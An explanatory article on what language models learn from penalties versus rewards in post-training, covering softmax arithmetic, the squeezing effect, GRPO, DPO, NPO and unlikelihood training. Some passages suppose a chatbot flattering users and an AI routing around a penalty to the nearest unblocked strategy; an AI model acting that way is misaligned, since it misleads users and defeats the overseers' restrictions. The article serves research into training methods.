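# What language models learn from penalties and what they learn from rewards

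## What it means to reward or penalise a language model's output

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their knowledge from predicting text on the internet. Much of the way they respond, and some of their skill at solving problems, comes from a later stage called post-training, when developers can reward an output to make it more likely or penalise it to make it less likely. Most current methods do both at once, which makes it hard to tell what each contributed. This matters when developers penalise every dishonest answer that a checker catches, because the model may become more honest in general or may only stop giving those particular answers.

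### Tokens, probabilities and updates

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. From the text so far, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67, 24 and 9 percent. The system draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response, so the model defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Researchers call this distribution the policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

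Training changes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers from which it computes the logits. For any response, we can use calculus to find the gradient, which is the direction in which small changes to the parameters would make that response more probable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) reduces a large family of training methods to this direction multiplied by a score for how good the response was. An update with a positive score, called a positive signal, moves the parameters along the gradient and makes the response more likely, while an update with a negative score, called a penalty, moves them the opposite way and makes it less likely.

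A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update that targets one response also shifts the probabilities of many others. Researchers have to measure how far a penalty's effects spread, because the definition of a penalty doesn't specify this.

A reward also specifies more than a penalty does. A rewarded response gives the model an example to copy, while a penalised response rules out one text among an enormous number and leaves open what should replace it. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard penalty objective has no learning target, and that it has no lower bound because the logarithm of a probability can always fall further.

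### Where the signals come from

Supervised fine-tuning uses only positive signals. Developers collect prompts with good responses, written by people or other models, and train the model to give each response a higher probability, token by token. In a variant called rejection sampling, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a scoring model ranks them, and developers fine-tune on the best. Training does not directly raise or lower the probability of the discarded answers.

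Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which a person or another model has marked one response as better. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on these pairs, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. An older method first fits a reward model to the comparisons, then trains the language model by reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores. In both methods the label is relative, so a rejected response may still be decent.

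In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores the model's answers. In Lambert's example, a prompt asks for the sum of all primes below 20, and a script extracts the final answer and checks that it equals 77. For code, the program runs unit tests. The model writes several answers to each question and is updated according to their scores. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) splits this procedure in two. Positive sample reinforcement (PSR) updates the model only on correct answers, and negative sample reinforcement (NSR) only on incorrect ones. Every token in an answer gets the same score, so a penalty for a wrong final number also applies to any correct steps before it.

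You cannot tell from the reward values alone whether a method uses penalties. Zhu and colleagues score answers +1 or −1, but many RLVR systems give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If these scores were used directly, a score of 0 would produce no update, and the training would be reward-only. But common algorithms such as group relative policy optimization (GRPO) subtract the average score for the question from each answer's score. If two answers out of eight are correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct answers enter the update at +0.75 and the wrong ones at −0.25, before any further rescaling. The wrong answers are therefore penalised even though they scored 0. When all eight answers are right, or all wrong, each score equals the average and the question produces no update. For this reason, according to Lambert, many developers keep only the problems that the starting model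 solves between 20 and 80 percent of the time.

A single model usually goes through all these settings. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, used about a million examples for supervised fine-tuning, then about a million preference pairs, then about 10,000 prompts with verifiable answers. Penalty-only training is less common. In practice, it is mainly used for machine unlearning, where developers try to remove private, harmful or copyrighted material from a model. Researchers also use it to study what penalties do in isolation. Wang and colleagues caution that results from such experiments may not carry over to training that mixes rewards and penalties, because the two interact as the model changes.

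### On-policy and off-policy data

Data are on-policy when the current model has just produced them, and off-policy when they come from a fixed dataset, another model or an older version of the same model. RLVR is on-policy or close to it, while standard DPO is off-policy. But Lambert notes that people who work on preference training often use "on-policy" for responses from the checkpoint that training started from.

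Some preference data come entirely from models other than the one being trained. Lambert recounts that the developers of the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 took the preferred responses from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B.

This distinction matters a good deal for penalties. An on-policy penalty applies to text the model actually writes, and the updates stop once the model stops making the mistakes. An off-policy penalty can apply to text the model would almost never have written, in which case there is little bad behaviour to remove but the penalty still changes the parameters.

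### Entropy and pass@k

Training can make a model more accurate while narrowing the range of answers it gives, and researchers use two measures to detect this. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over alternatives. Its formula, in bits, is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each alternative. Entropy is zero when one alternative has all the probability and largest when all are equally likely. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

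Suppose two models face the same two problems. Model A always gets the first right and always gives the same wrong answer to the second. Model B gives the right answer to each problem 30 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 70 percent of the time. The entropy of model A's answers is zero, and the entropy of model B's is about 0.88 bits on each problem. With one attempt per problem, A does better, with a pass@1 of 50 percent compared with B's 30 percent. With ten attempts, A still solves only the first problem, while B's pass@10 is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 percent.

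Drawing exactly k answers per problem gives a noisy estimate, so Zhu and colleagues draw a larger number n (up to 256), count the c correct ones, and compute 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k). C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and the fraction is the chance that k answers picked at random from the n are all wrong.

The choice of k can reverse a conclusion about whether training helped. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025), RLVR steadily raised pass@1, averaged over four benchmarks, but pass@256 fell below the starting model's after about 300 training steps. The model got better at solving problems in one attempt but lost some solutions it could previously reach. Pass@1 is the relevant measure for someone who asks a chatbot once, while a large k suits settings where a program can check many attempts and keep a correct one. A large k also counts lucky guesses as successes when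 answers are short numbers.

Entropy needs similar care because it measures the spread of a model's output probabilities, not its skill. A model that wrote random tokens would have very high entropy. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), penalty-only training maintained the entropy of Qwen2.5-7B, but reward-only training gave better results on logic tasks, where the model was initially weak.

### Two meanings of "negative reinforcement"

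The title of Zhu and colleagues' paper uses "negative reinforcement" for lowering the probability of wrong answers. In psychology, the phrase means nearly the opposite. *The Role of Dopamine in the Context of Aversive Stimuli* restates the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's definition of a negative reinforcer as an event whose removal strengthens the response that came before it. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Operant Conditioning* gives the example of taking aspirin, which relieves a headache and so makes the person more likely to take aspirin next time. "Negative" refers to the removal of something unpleasant. An event that makes a behaviour rarer is punishment, and the chapter explicitly states that negative reinforcement is not punishment.

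Some machine-learning papers use "negative reinforcement" for what psychologists call punishment. Others use "negative learning" or "negative gradient" for much the same thing. The word "penalty" avoids confusion between the two fields' terms.

In its account of physical punishment in children, the textbook describes punished behaviour as "suppressed, not forgotten", and gives the example of a child who stops swearing at home but continues elsewhere. It also lists effects well beyond the punished act, such as fear of the person who punishes. These observations suggest what to look for in a language model, but they are not evidence about one. A child remembers the punishment and can anticipate the next, whereas a training penalty directly alters the parameters that produced the output.

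### Four tests of breadth

A penalty can cause narrow suppression, where the penalised output becomes rare but related behaviour stays the same, or broad change, where behaviour also shifts on prompts and tasks unlike those in training. If developers penalise a model whenever it agrees with a user's false claim about history, four tests would help to show which of the two has happened.

1. Rewordings of the trained prompts. The same false claim arrives in other words, in another language or halfway through a long conversation. If the model agrees with it again, the training suppressed little more than a set of phrasings.
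2. Related but different behaviours. The model could still praise a bad poem because the user wrote it, or abandon a correct sum when the user objects. A drop in these as well would suggest that the penalty reached a general tendency to please.
3. Unrelated tasks. Developers compare the model's coding, its translations and the length and tone of its answers with what they were before. A shift here is broad, but it may be plain damage.
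4. Return of the behaviour. Developers retrain the model lightly on a few examples of agreeing with false claims, or change the context with a role-play or new standing instructions. A quick return suggests that the tendency survived underneath.

Testing whether a behaviour returns with retraining measures the depth of a change more than its breadth, since a change can affect many prompts and still be easy to reverse. The test also needs a comparison, because a little retraining can teach a model a behaviour it never had. A quick return is informative only if it is quicker than the behaviour's appearance in a similar model that never showed it before.

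Published experiments cover these tests unevenly. Zhu and colleagues trained on 7,500 mathematics problems from the MATH dataset and tested on new problems from that dataset and from two mathematics competitions. The new problems are more than rewordings of the training problems, but they test the same skill. Wang and colleagues trained with DPO on one collection of preference data and also examined prompts from another that covers similar requests for help, which is closer to a test of related behaviour. For unrelated tasks, Lambert cites Tülu 3, which kept its abilities across a broad set of evaluations after reinforcement learning on mathematics prompts. However, that training used both rewards and penalties, so it cannot show what penalties alone would have done.

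There are three competing views about what such tests will find. The first is that penalties block particular outputs but leave the underlying tendency in place. The second is that penalties alone can improve a model broadly, because the probability they remove shifts to better answers that the model was already likely to give. The third is that the model learns from rewarded examples, while penalties mostly keep it from settling too early on a few answers.

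## What one update does to the probabilities

All three views depend on where the probability goes when a penalty makes an output less likely. For a single token after a fixed text, the softmax function determines this exactly, and an example with a four-token vocabulary shows most of what matters.

### Raising and lowering one token

Token i has logit z_i and probability p_i, with log p_i = z_i − log Σ_j exp(z_j). To reward a token y, training moves each logit in the direction that raises log p_y. The derivative of log p_y is 1 − p_y with respect to the logit of y, and −p_i with respect to the logit of any other token i. With step size η, a reward therefore adds η(1 − p_y) to the logit of y and subtracts ηp_i from the logit of each other token i. A penalty reverses the signs, subtracting η(1 − p_y) from the logit of y and adding ηp_i to each of the others.

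Real training adjusts the model's parameters rather than changing the logits directly. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) derives the same rule for a simplified network in which only the last layer learns. In that network, the effective step size also includes the squared length of the last layer's input vector, so the same learning rate can produce a much larger change on some inputs than on others.

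This example uses four tokens, A, B, C and D, with probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and a step size of 1. Penalising A changes the logits by −0.50, +0.30, +0.15 and +0.05. Multiplying each probability by e raised to its change gives 0.303, 0.405, 0.174 and 0.053. Dividing these by their total, 0.935, gives the new probabilities. The table shows this update and three others (some rows don't add up to exactly 1 because of rounding).

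| Update | A | B | C | D | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1.65 |
| Reward A | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 1.36 |
| Penalise A | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 1.73 |
| Penalise D | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 1.43 |
| Reward D | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1.90 |

When training penalises A, every other token gains probability, and B gains most because the model already gave it a higher probability than C or D. The penalty contains no information about whether B is correct, so the update can improve the model without a rewarded example, or it can replace one mistake with another.

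### The squeezing effect

Penalising D lowers its probability by about 0.04 but raises A's by about 0.08, because B and C lose probability as well. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect, where a penalty on an already unlikely output moves probability to the most likely one.

A small penalty on token y raises the probability of another token i only if p_i is greater than S − p_y, where S is the sum of the squares of all the probabilities (0.365 here). This is because the penalty multiplies the probability of each other token by about 1 + ηp_i, and dividing by the new total then divides every probability by about 1 + η(S − p_y). For a penalty on D the threshold is 0.315, so A gains and B, which is just below it, does not. For a penalty on A the threshold is negative, so every alternative gains. A penalty on the most likely token has this effect in any distribution, because S can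 never exceed the largest probability. When one token holds nearly all the probability, S is close to 1, and a penalty on a rare token lowers the probability of every token except the most likely one. Trained language models are often in this state, since few of the tokens in a large vocabulary make sense at any given point.

Ren and Sutherland prove two parts of this for steps of any size. The penalised token always loses probability, and the most likely of the other tokens always gains it. They illustrate the rest with a simulated 50-class classifier. When all classes were about equally likely, the probability lost by a penalised class spread evenly over the others. When a handful of classes dominated, a penalty on the top class moved probability to the next most likely classes and left the unlikely ones almost unchanged. But when the penalised class started at a probability of about 0.00001,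 the top class gained sharply and all the others lost probability, including those that had been fairly likely. The effect was stronger with 1,000 classes, and language models usually have vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens.

This classifier doesn't process sentences, and only one of its layers learns, so it can't show how large the effect is in a language model. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the same simplification, treating a penalty as ordinary training with a negative learning rate. It also reports that several of the phenomena appear when researchers fine-tune real language models.

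For small steps, a reward changes the probabilities by the same amounts as a penalty on the same token, but in the opposite direction. Rewarding D takes probability mostly from A and slightly raises C. As the entropy column shows, rewarding the most likely token or penalising a rare one narrows the distribution, while penalising the most likely token or rewarding a rare one widens it. Rewards and penalties can therefore each make a model more or less varied, depending on which outputs they are applied to.

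### From tokens to whole responses

A penalty on a whole response applies this rule at every position, each time with the preceding text as context. Preference training also rewards another response to the same prompt, and at a single position the reward and penalty together can remove the squeeze. If one update rewards B and penalises D, the terms in p_i cancel. B's logit rises by 1, D's falls by 1, and those of A and C don't change. The probabilities become 0.34, 0.55, 0.10 and 0.01, so this time A, the most likely token before the update, loses probability.

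*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) explains why this cancellation doesn't protect whole responses: it happens only when the preceding text is the same. Once the preferred and rejected responses have diverged, training rewards nothing in the contexts where the rejected tokens appear, so the penalties there act almost alone. Ren sums up the accumulated result as "Positive gradients scatter, negative gradients unite." Rewards in different places raise the probabilities of different tokens, while penalties on rare tokens keep raising the probability of whichever token is already most likely.

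To test this, Ren trained a small model to predict each token from the one before it, with a vocabulary of 16 tokens. The rewarded and penalised sequences were equally long, and every token in them was drawn at random. Rewards alone made the predictions flatter, as expected for a model learning to imitate random text. Adding penalties of equal strength made the predictions more peaked. Nothing in the data favoured any token over another, so the peaks must have come from the updates themselves.

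Ren also looked for the missing probability in real language models during DPO. For each prompt, Ren took the preferred response and recorded, at every position, the token that the model considered most likely given the text so far. These tokens may not form a sensible sentence together. The probability of this sequence rose throughout training, while the probability of the other responses Ren tracked fell. Even the preferred responses became less likely, which is known as likelihood displacement. Ren suggests that this build-up of probability on a few tokens contributes to the repetitive text that some models produce after long preference training.

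### Three forms of penalty

The worked example used the simplest penalty, which lowers log p directly. Researchers have also used penalties that weaken as the output becomes rarer. For a single token, each penalty's loss depends only on that token's probability, so they all move the logits in the same direction and shift probability to the same tokens. They differ only in how far they move the logits, and this difference is large for rare outputs.

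The plain penalty's gradient with respect to log p has a constant size of 1, so one update lowers the token's logit by η(1 − p), which approaches the full step size η as p approaches zero. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, point out that on a fixed dataset, training can improve this objective without limit by driving the probability of just one penalised response towards zero. Without safeguards, the logits fall towards minus infinity and the model eventually breaks down.

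Unlikelihood training instead minimises −log(1 − p), which is never below zero. Its gradient with respect to log p is p/(1 − p), so the token's logit falls by only ηp. Penalising D this way lowers its probability from 0.050 to 0.047 and raises A's from 0.500 to 0.505, so there is very little squeeze. The logit falls most for confident mistakes, and at a probability of 0.9 it falls nine times as much as under the plain penalty.

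Negative preference optimization (NPO) comes from machine unlearning. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives its loss as (2/β)log(1 + exp(βΔ)), where Δ is the log-probability of the response under the current model minus its log-probability under a frozen reference model. Its force on the log-probability is 2σ(βΔ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). If the current model is a copy of the reference, Δ is zero and the force is 1, the same as for the plain penalty. When the response is a tenth as likely under the current model as under the reference, the force is 0.18 with β = 1 and 0.89 with β = 0.1. A small β therefore keeps NPO close to the plain penalty for a long time.

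The next table shows how far each penalty lowers a token's logit in one step of size 1. The NPO row assumes β = 1 and a reference probability of 0.5.

| Penalty | Loss | p = 0.5 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | log p | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.999 |
| Unlikelihood | −log(1 − p) | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| NPO | (2/β)log(1 + exp(βΔ)) | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.004 |

NPO resembles unlikelihood here only because the token was common in the reference model. If D has a probability of 0.05 in both the current and reference models, the first NPO step is identical to the plain one and causes the same squeeze. NPO's effect depends on how much rarer an output has become, not on how rare it is, so it limits how long a squeeze lasts but doesn't prevent one from starting.

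Le Roux and colleagues similarly shrink the penalty as a response becomes less likely. They multiply each penalty by the ratio of the response's current probability to its probability under the model that wrote it, capped at 1, and leave rewards at full weight. They argue that this factor must be able to reach zero, because any fixed minimum would eventually cause the same breakdown as the plain penalty. In their tests with Llama 3 8B on grade-school mathematics, combining rewards with plain penalties badly damaged performance as the data grew stale, while the version with scaled penalties kept improving.

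### How rare outputs come to be penalised

On-policy sampling also makes the average penalty on an output shrink as the output becomes rarer. The model in the example writes D only 5 percent of the time, so a rule that penalises D whenever it appears lowers D's logit by 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05 per sample on average. Training on a dataset that lists D as a bad output lowers the logit by the full 0.95 each time. Le Roux and colleagues make the same point about whole responses, that on-policy training avoids runaway penalties because a response with a tiny probability is rarely sampled and so rarely penalised.

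Penalties on common outputs also offset the squeeze. Suppose training penalised every sampled token. A's logit would fall by 0.5 when A was sampled, which is half the time, and rise by 0.5 otherwise. The average change is zero for A, and also for B, C and D. Penalising everything the model writes therefore has no effect on average, though individual updates still change the model.

Fixed datasets lack both protections. Ren and Sutherland note that the preferred and the rejected response may both be unlikely under the trained model. Training then repeatedly penalises rare outputs, with no matching penalties on the outputs the model is most likely to produce.

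However, squeezing may still affect on-policy training. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SPS* that it also limits exploration in reinforcement learning on the model's own answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and found that pass@128 on problems from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition didn't rise steadily with more training, whether they used 3,000, 5,000 or 10,000 questions. This evidence is indirect, because rewarding answers that are already common would also narrow the range of answers the model gives. Still, squeezing can occur in long answers because they are likely to contain some improbable tokens. Suppose that at each position, the tokens with probabilities below 1 percent have a combined probability of 2 percent. A 1,000-token answer would then contain about 20 such tokens, and a plain penalty on the answer would push each of them down with nearly full force.

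Under on-policy sampling, a rare token is seldom penalised, but each penalty has a large effect. When the model samples a token with probability p, a plain penalty lowers its logit by η(1 − p), which is close to η if p is small. The average effect is proportional to p(1 − p), where the extra factor of p accounts for how often the token is sampled. Applying that factor to each sampled penalty as well would count the token's rarity twice. Zhu and colleagues' token-level analysis gives the average effect, because it writes the loss in terms of the probability itself, not its logarithm. *AGPO* (2026) writes the penalty part of their method in the logarithmic form, which gives the η(1 − p) change for a sampled token.

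### Why reward-only and penalty-only training should be identical

If a checker marks every possible answer as correct or incorrect, then P(correct) = 1 − P(incorrect) for any prompt, so raising the first probability is the same as lowering the second. In Zhu and colleagues' notation, the reward-only loss is minus the total probability of correct answers, and the penalty-only loss is the total probability of incorrect ones. These losses always differ by 1, so their gradients are the same.

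Suppose B is the only correct token. Reward-only training updates on the 30 percent of samples that are B, and each update adds 0.7 to B's logit, for an average of +0.21 per sample. Penalty-only training updates on the other 70 percent, and each update adds 0.3 to B's logit, which also averages +0.21. For A's logit, penalties contribute an average of −0.25 from the half of samples that are A and +0.10 from the fifth that are C or D. The total is −0.15, the same as in reward-only training. Penalty-only training never updates on samples of B, but it penalises every other token, which over enough samples provides the same information as rewarding B.

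The equality holds for every parameter of the model, not only for the logits on one prompt. With exact gradients, reward-only and penalty-only training would therefore follow the same path and have the same effects on every other prompt and task. The differences Zhu and colleagues measured must come from how practical training departs from the exact calculation.

### What breaks the equality

Zhu and colleagues sampled eight answers per prompt. If two are correct, reward-only training raises the probability of those two, and penalty-only training lowers the probability of the other six. The reward-only update equals the penalty-only update plus a small step that makes all eight answers more likely, whether right or wrong. This extra step is supervised fine-tuning on the answers the model has just written. It averages zero over many fresh samples, but usually not in any one group.

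The difference is greatest on hard problems. If the model solves a problem 10 percent of the time, all eight answers are wrong in 43 percent of groups. Reward-only training then learns nothing from the group, while penalty-only training makes eight updates. (This applies to raw scores of +1 and −1, not to GRPO.)

Updates like those eight give only a weak signal towards the correct answer. Xu and colleagues argue that a group of failures gives no grounded indication of where the probability should go, and their method ignores such groups. Averaged over many all-wrong groups, however, the penalties still favour the correct answer, because it is the only answer that is never penalized. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.01, its logit rises by about 0.01 per penalty, while the same penalty may lower the logit of a wrong answer by nearly 1. For problems that the model almost never solves,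 a penalty therefore mostly moves probability among wrong answers.

The remainder becomes a systematic effect when the samples come from an older version of the model. Zhu and colleagues drew answers for 1,024 prompts at a time and updated the model in batches of 256, so three of every four updates used answers from a model that had already changed. Making all of those answers more likely pulls the current model back towards the older one. This pull is part of reward-only training but not penalty-only training.

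Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, study this by varying a single number, the baseline V. REINFORCE is the basic algorithm that multiplies each response's gradient by its score. Here the score is r − V, where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so training is reward-only when V = 0 and penalty-only when V = 1. V changes what the model learns in off-policy training, but on-policy it has no effect on the average update, and developers choose it only to reduce noise. Le Roux and colleagues show that a positive baseline pushes the model away from the distribution that produced the samples and a negative one pulls it closer. Arnal and colleagues recommend a baseline below the average reward, which *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*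 (2026) both describe as adding imitation of the older model.

Arnal and colleagues also work out what training converges to when the samples come from a fixed distribution and each response has its own logit. If V is below the average reward of the samples, the final model does at least as well as the model that produced the samples, and it can still give several answers. When V reaches the average reward, the set of answers the final model can give suddenly shrinks, usually to one.

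Suppose B and C are the correct tokens among the four, so the average reward is 0.45. With V = 0, the paper's formula gives a final model that assigns B 67 percent and C 33 percent, in proportion to their original probabilities. With V = 0.2, the split is 74 to 26, and with V = 0.45, B gets all the probability. Penalty-only training corresponds to V = 1, well above 0.45. At that value, the outcome depends on where training started, and a model that was already nearly certain of A could end up giving A all the probability, even though A is wrong.

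Nobody trains a language model to this limit, and resampling every few steps keeps training far from it. But the result does show, contrary to a common expectation, that penalties can destroy the variety of a model's answers when the samples are old. Zhu and colleagues found that penalty-only training preserved variety, but their samples were nearly fresh.

Arnal and colleagues reason that a model should concentrate on another model's successes, because it has less to learn from failures it might never have produced itself. Le Roux and colleagues object that lowering the baseline works by partly ignoring the failures, which limits how much a model can learn before it needs new samples. They would rather keep the failures and taper the penalties. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) compared a lowered baseline with GRPO on stale samples. The lowered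 baseline did modestly better, averaging 48.4 percent over seven mathematics benchmarks against 46.4 percent for GRPO. It was worse on the three sets drawn from the AMC and AIME competitions and better on the other four.

Subtracting the group average also breaks the symmetry between rewards and penalties. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) shows that after the subtraction, correct answers and wrong answers carry the same total weight in a group. But penalties on different wrong answers partly cancel, since each raises the logits of the answers that the others lower. If a share p of answers is correct, the exact calculation attributes a share 1 − p of the net update to the rewards and p to the penalties. Rewards therefore account for seven-eighths of the net update on a problem that the model solves one time in eight, but only one-eighth on a problem that it solves seven times in eight.

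GRPO then divides the scores by their standard deviation. With one correct answer in eight, that answer scores +2.65 and each wrong one −0.38, and with seven correct, each correct answer scores +0.38 and the wrong one −2.65. This rescales every score in a group by the same factor, so it mainly changes how much each problem counts, not the balance between rewards and penalties within a problem. Many systems also average the loss over the tokens of each answer, so a token in a 1,000-token answer receives half the penalty of a token in a 500-token answer. If wrong answers tend to be longer than correct ones, this weakens the penalties relative to the rewards. The reward-only and penalty-only losses then no longer add up as the identity requires, even with perfect sampling.

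Clipping is a safeguard for updates on slightly old samples. Under the standard rule, a token stops receiving updates once its probability has moved too far in the intended direction. The limit is often 20 percent of the token's probability when it was sampled. A rewarded token that started at 0.01 therefore stops at 0.012, and a penalised one stops at 0.008. A rewarded token that started at 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching the limit. The rule restrains rewards for rare tokens much more than rewards for common ones, and it prevents the runaway penalties that Le Roux and colleagues describe. Zhu and colleagues argue that clipping does not affect their analysis because it never reverses the direction of an update. That is correct for each token, but clipping stops updates for some tokens in a batch and not others, which changes the batch's total update. *ASymPO* (2026) says that clipping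 keeps rewards and penalties in balance, and reports that training becomes unstable when stale samples upset that balance.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

Everything so far, apart from the equality of exact gradients, concerns probabilities on the prompt that received the update. But the update also affects prompts that were never used in training, because all prompts share the model's parameters. Arnal and colleagues point out that training would be practically impossible without this sharing, because it uses only a handful of answers to each question. Training on "Please solve 2 + 3 = ?" helps the model answer "Compute 2 + 3 = ?" because it processes the two similarly.

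Ren and Sutherland split the effect of one small update on another prompt into three factors. The first is the push on the trained prompt's logits, derived above. The second measures how similarly the two prompts' logits depend on the model's parameters. The third converts the resulting logit changes into changes in probabilities on the other prompt. They illustrate this with a network that recognises handwritten digits. Training it to label an image as 4 also raised the probability of "4" for images of a 9, which look similar, and had little effect on images that look different.

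A penalty reverses the first factor and leaves the other two unchanged. For a small enough step, penalising a response therefore affects the same prompts as rewarding it would, equally strongly but in the opposite direction. The squeeze spreads in the same way. According to Ren, how much it disturbs another response depends on how severe it was on the trained prompt, how similarly the model treats the two, and how confident the model already was in the other response.

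The middle factor is hard to determine because it depends on what the model has learned and doesn't follow from the softmax function. Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative influence of one example on others stays fairly stable during training, and they report experiments that support this. Calculating this factor for a full-sized model takes a lot of compute. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which applies the same formula to models that refuse harmless requests, considers only the first token of each response to keep the problem manageable. If a developer penalises a model for praising one bad poem, the formula implies that its praise for bad business plans will fall only if the model uses largely the same parameters to produce both kinds of praise. Experiments are needed to determine whether it does.

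## The view that penalties block outputs and leave the tendency

Suppose developers penalise a chatbot whenever it opens a reply with "What a brilliant question!" The phrase disappears, and the chatbot starts telling users how insightful they are instead. People who hold the first view expect most penalties to work like this. Their argument has four premises:

1. A penalty acts only on outputs that appear in training and that a checker flags.
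2. It does not specify what should replace them.
3. The probability therefore moves to the next likeliest output, which often serves the same purpose.
4. Behaviour that nobody penalised weakens only as far as it depends on the same machinery inside the model as the penalised output.

As the softmax arithmetic showed, penalising a common output shifts probability mostly to the most likely alternatives, whether they are good or bad. The argument that the tendency remains therefore requires a further reason to expect the replacement output to have the same fault.

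### Goals that outlast the penalty

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in an online encyclopedia with many articles on AI alignment, gives one reason for this view. If an AI judges a strategy to be the best way to reach its goal and its designers add a penalty to rule that strategy out, the next-best strategy may be the most similar one that the penalty doesn't cover. For example, if the goal is human happiness and the designers forbid the AI to give people heroin, it may find another drug with much the same effect.

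The entry predicts this when the AI searches for ways to reach a goal, has too many alternatives for the designers to list, and lacks a complete definition of what the designers value. Noughts and crosses doesn't meet these conditions, because designers can check that no other square is a disguised version of the centre.

In this argument, the original goal keeps operating after the designers add the penalty. Similarly, when developers subtract penalties from a flawed reward in reinforcement learning, the reward still favours whatever made the penalised output score well. Penalty-only training has no such reward, so the output that replaces the penalised one depends on what the model was already likely to write. The argument is therefore much stronger for a penalty added to a bad reward than for a penalty alone.

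A penalty can also cover more than the behaviour that prompted it. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* restates the problem for an AI that maximises a reward under added restrictions, and considers a "semi-general patch" as a solution. A rule against all flattery leaves fewer close substitutes than a rule against one phrase, if the checker can recognise flattery.

In *Positive values seem more robust and lasting than prohibitions*, Alex Turner gives a different reason, which would apply even to a penalty that worked. Turner describes an agent's values as "shards", learned influences on its decisions that become active in particular situations. A baby who enjoys juice first learns to drink it when it is in front of her, then to turn towards it when it is nearby, and later to go and find it. Each new habit leads to more juice, which strengthens the habits, until she can plan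 ahead to get some. Turner argues that a prohibition such as "don't kill" cannot build on itself like this. It stays simple, and the agent may find plans that serve its more sophisticated goals without triggering the prohibition. Turner would rather train an AI to protect people than train it not to kill them.

Turner presents this as an intuition and doesn't test it with an experiment. One commenter on the post attributes the difference to how much the outcome depends on the agent's choices. The baby gets juice only if she makes the right moves, so there is always more to learn. An agent that stays well away from killing anyone gets the same result whatever else it does, so it learns nothing further about killing. But a child who always carried a juice dispenser would stop learning about juice too. GRPO likewise learns nothing from a question when every answer to it gets the same score.

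In another exchange, one commenter doubts that the sign of a reward matters, because adding a constant to every reward does not change which action is best. The reply is that this holds only for an agent that already behaves optimally, and that in an agent that is still learning, positive reward strengthens the circuits behind an action and negative reward weakens them. This supports a difference between rewards and penalties, but it counts against the view that penalties leave the tendency in place. If a penalty weakens the circuit that produced an output, everything else the circuit produces should weaken too.

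### What replaced repeated words

Around 2019, language models got stuck in loops when they always chose the most likely next token, so repetition was an obvious behaviour to penalise. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, found that 43 percent of the short sequences in one model's continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5 percent in human text.

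The unlikelihood loss was used to penalise repetition in two ways. The token-level method used human text. At each position, training rewarded the true next token and penalised every other token that had already appeared. In the sequence-level method, the model wrote its own continuation, and training penalised the tokens in any repeated phrase. This method substantially reduced repetition in fewer than 1,500 updates. Both methods also included ordinary training on human text, so neither used penalties alone.

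Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*, objected that the token-level penalty also raises the probability of irrelevant tokens. Under Welleck and colleagues' formula, with one penalised token and equal weight on the reward and the penalty, this happens only if the penalised token has a probability above 0.5. Below that, the reward for the true next token lowers the probability of irrelevant tokens more than the penalty raises it.

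Penalising one token can also raise the probability of another penalised token. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the unlikelihood loss penalises the first and the last. One step of size 1 lowers the first to 0.37 but raises the last from 0.10 to 0.11, because the penalty on the first token pushes the last one up by more than its own penalty pushes it down.

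Jiang and colleagues proposed a contrastive loss, which raises the logit of the true next token relative to those of recently used tokens, without directly changing any other logits. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, with each method. The table shows how much of the resulting text consisted of repeated four-token sequences when the model always chose the most likely next token.

| Training | Repeated four-token sequences (%) |
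|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.9 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 33.9 |
| Token-level, then sequence-level unlikelihood | 14.4 |
| Contrastive loss with ordinary fine-tuning | 0.8 |
| Human text | 1.1 |

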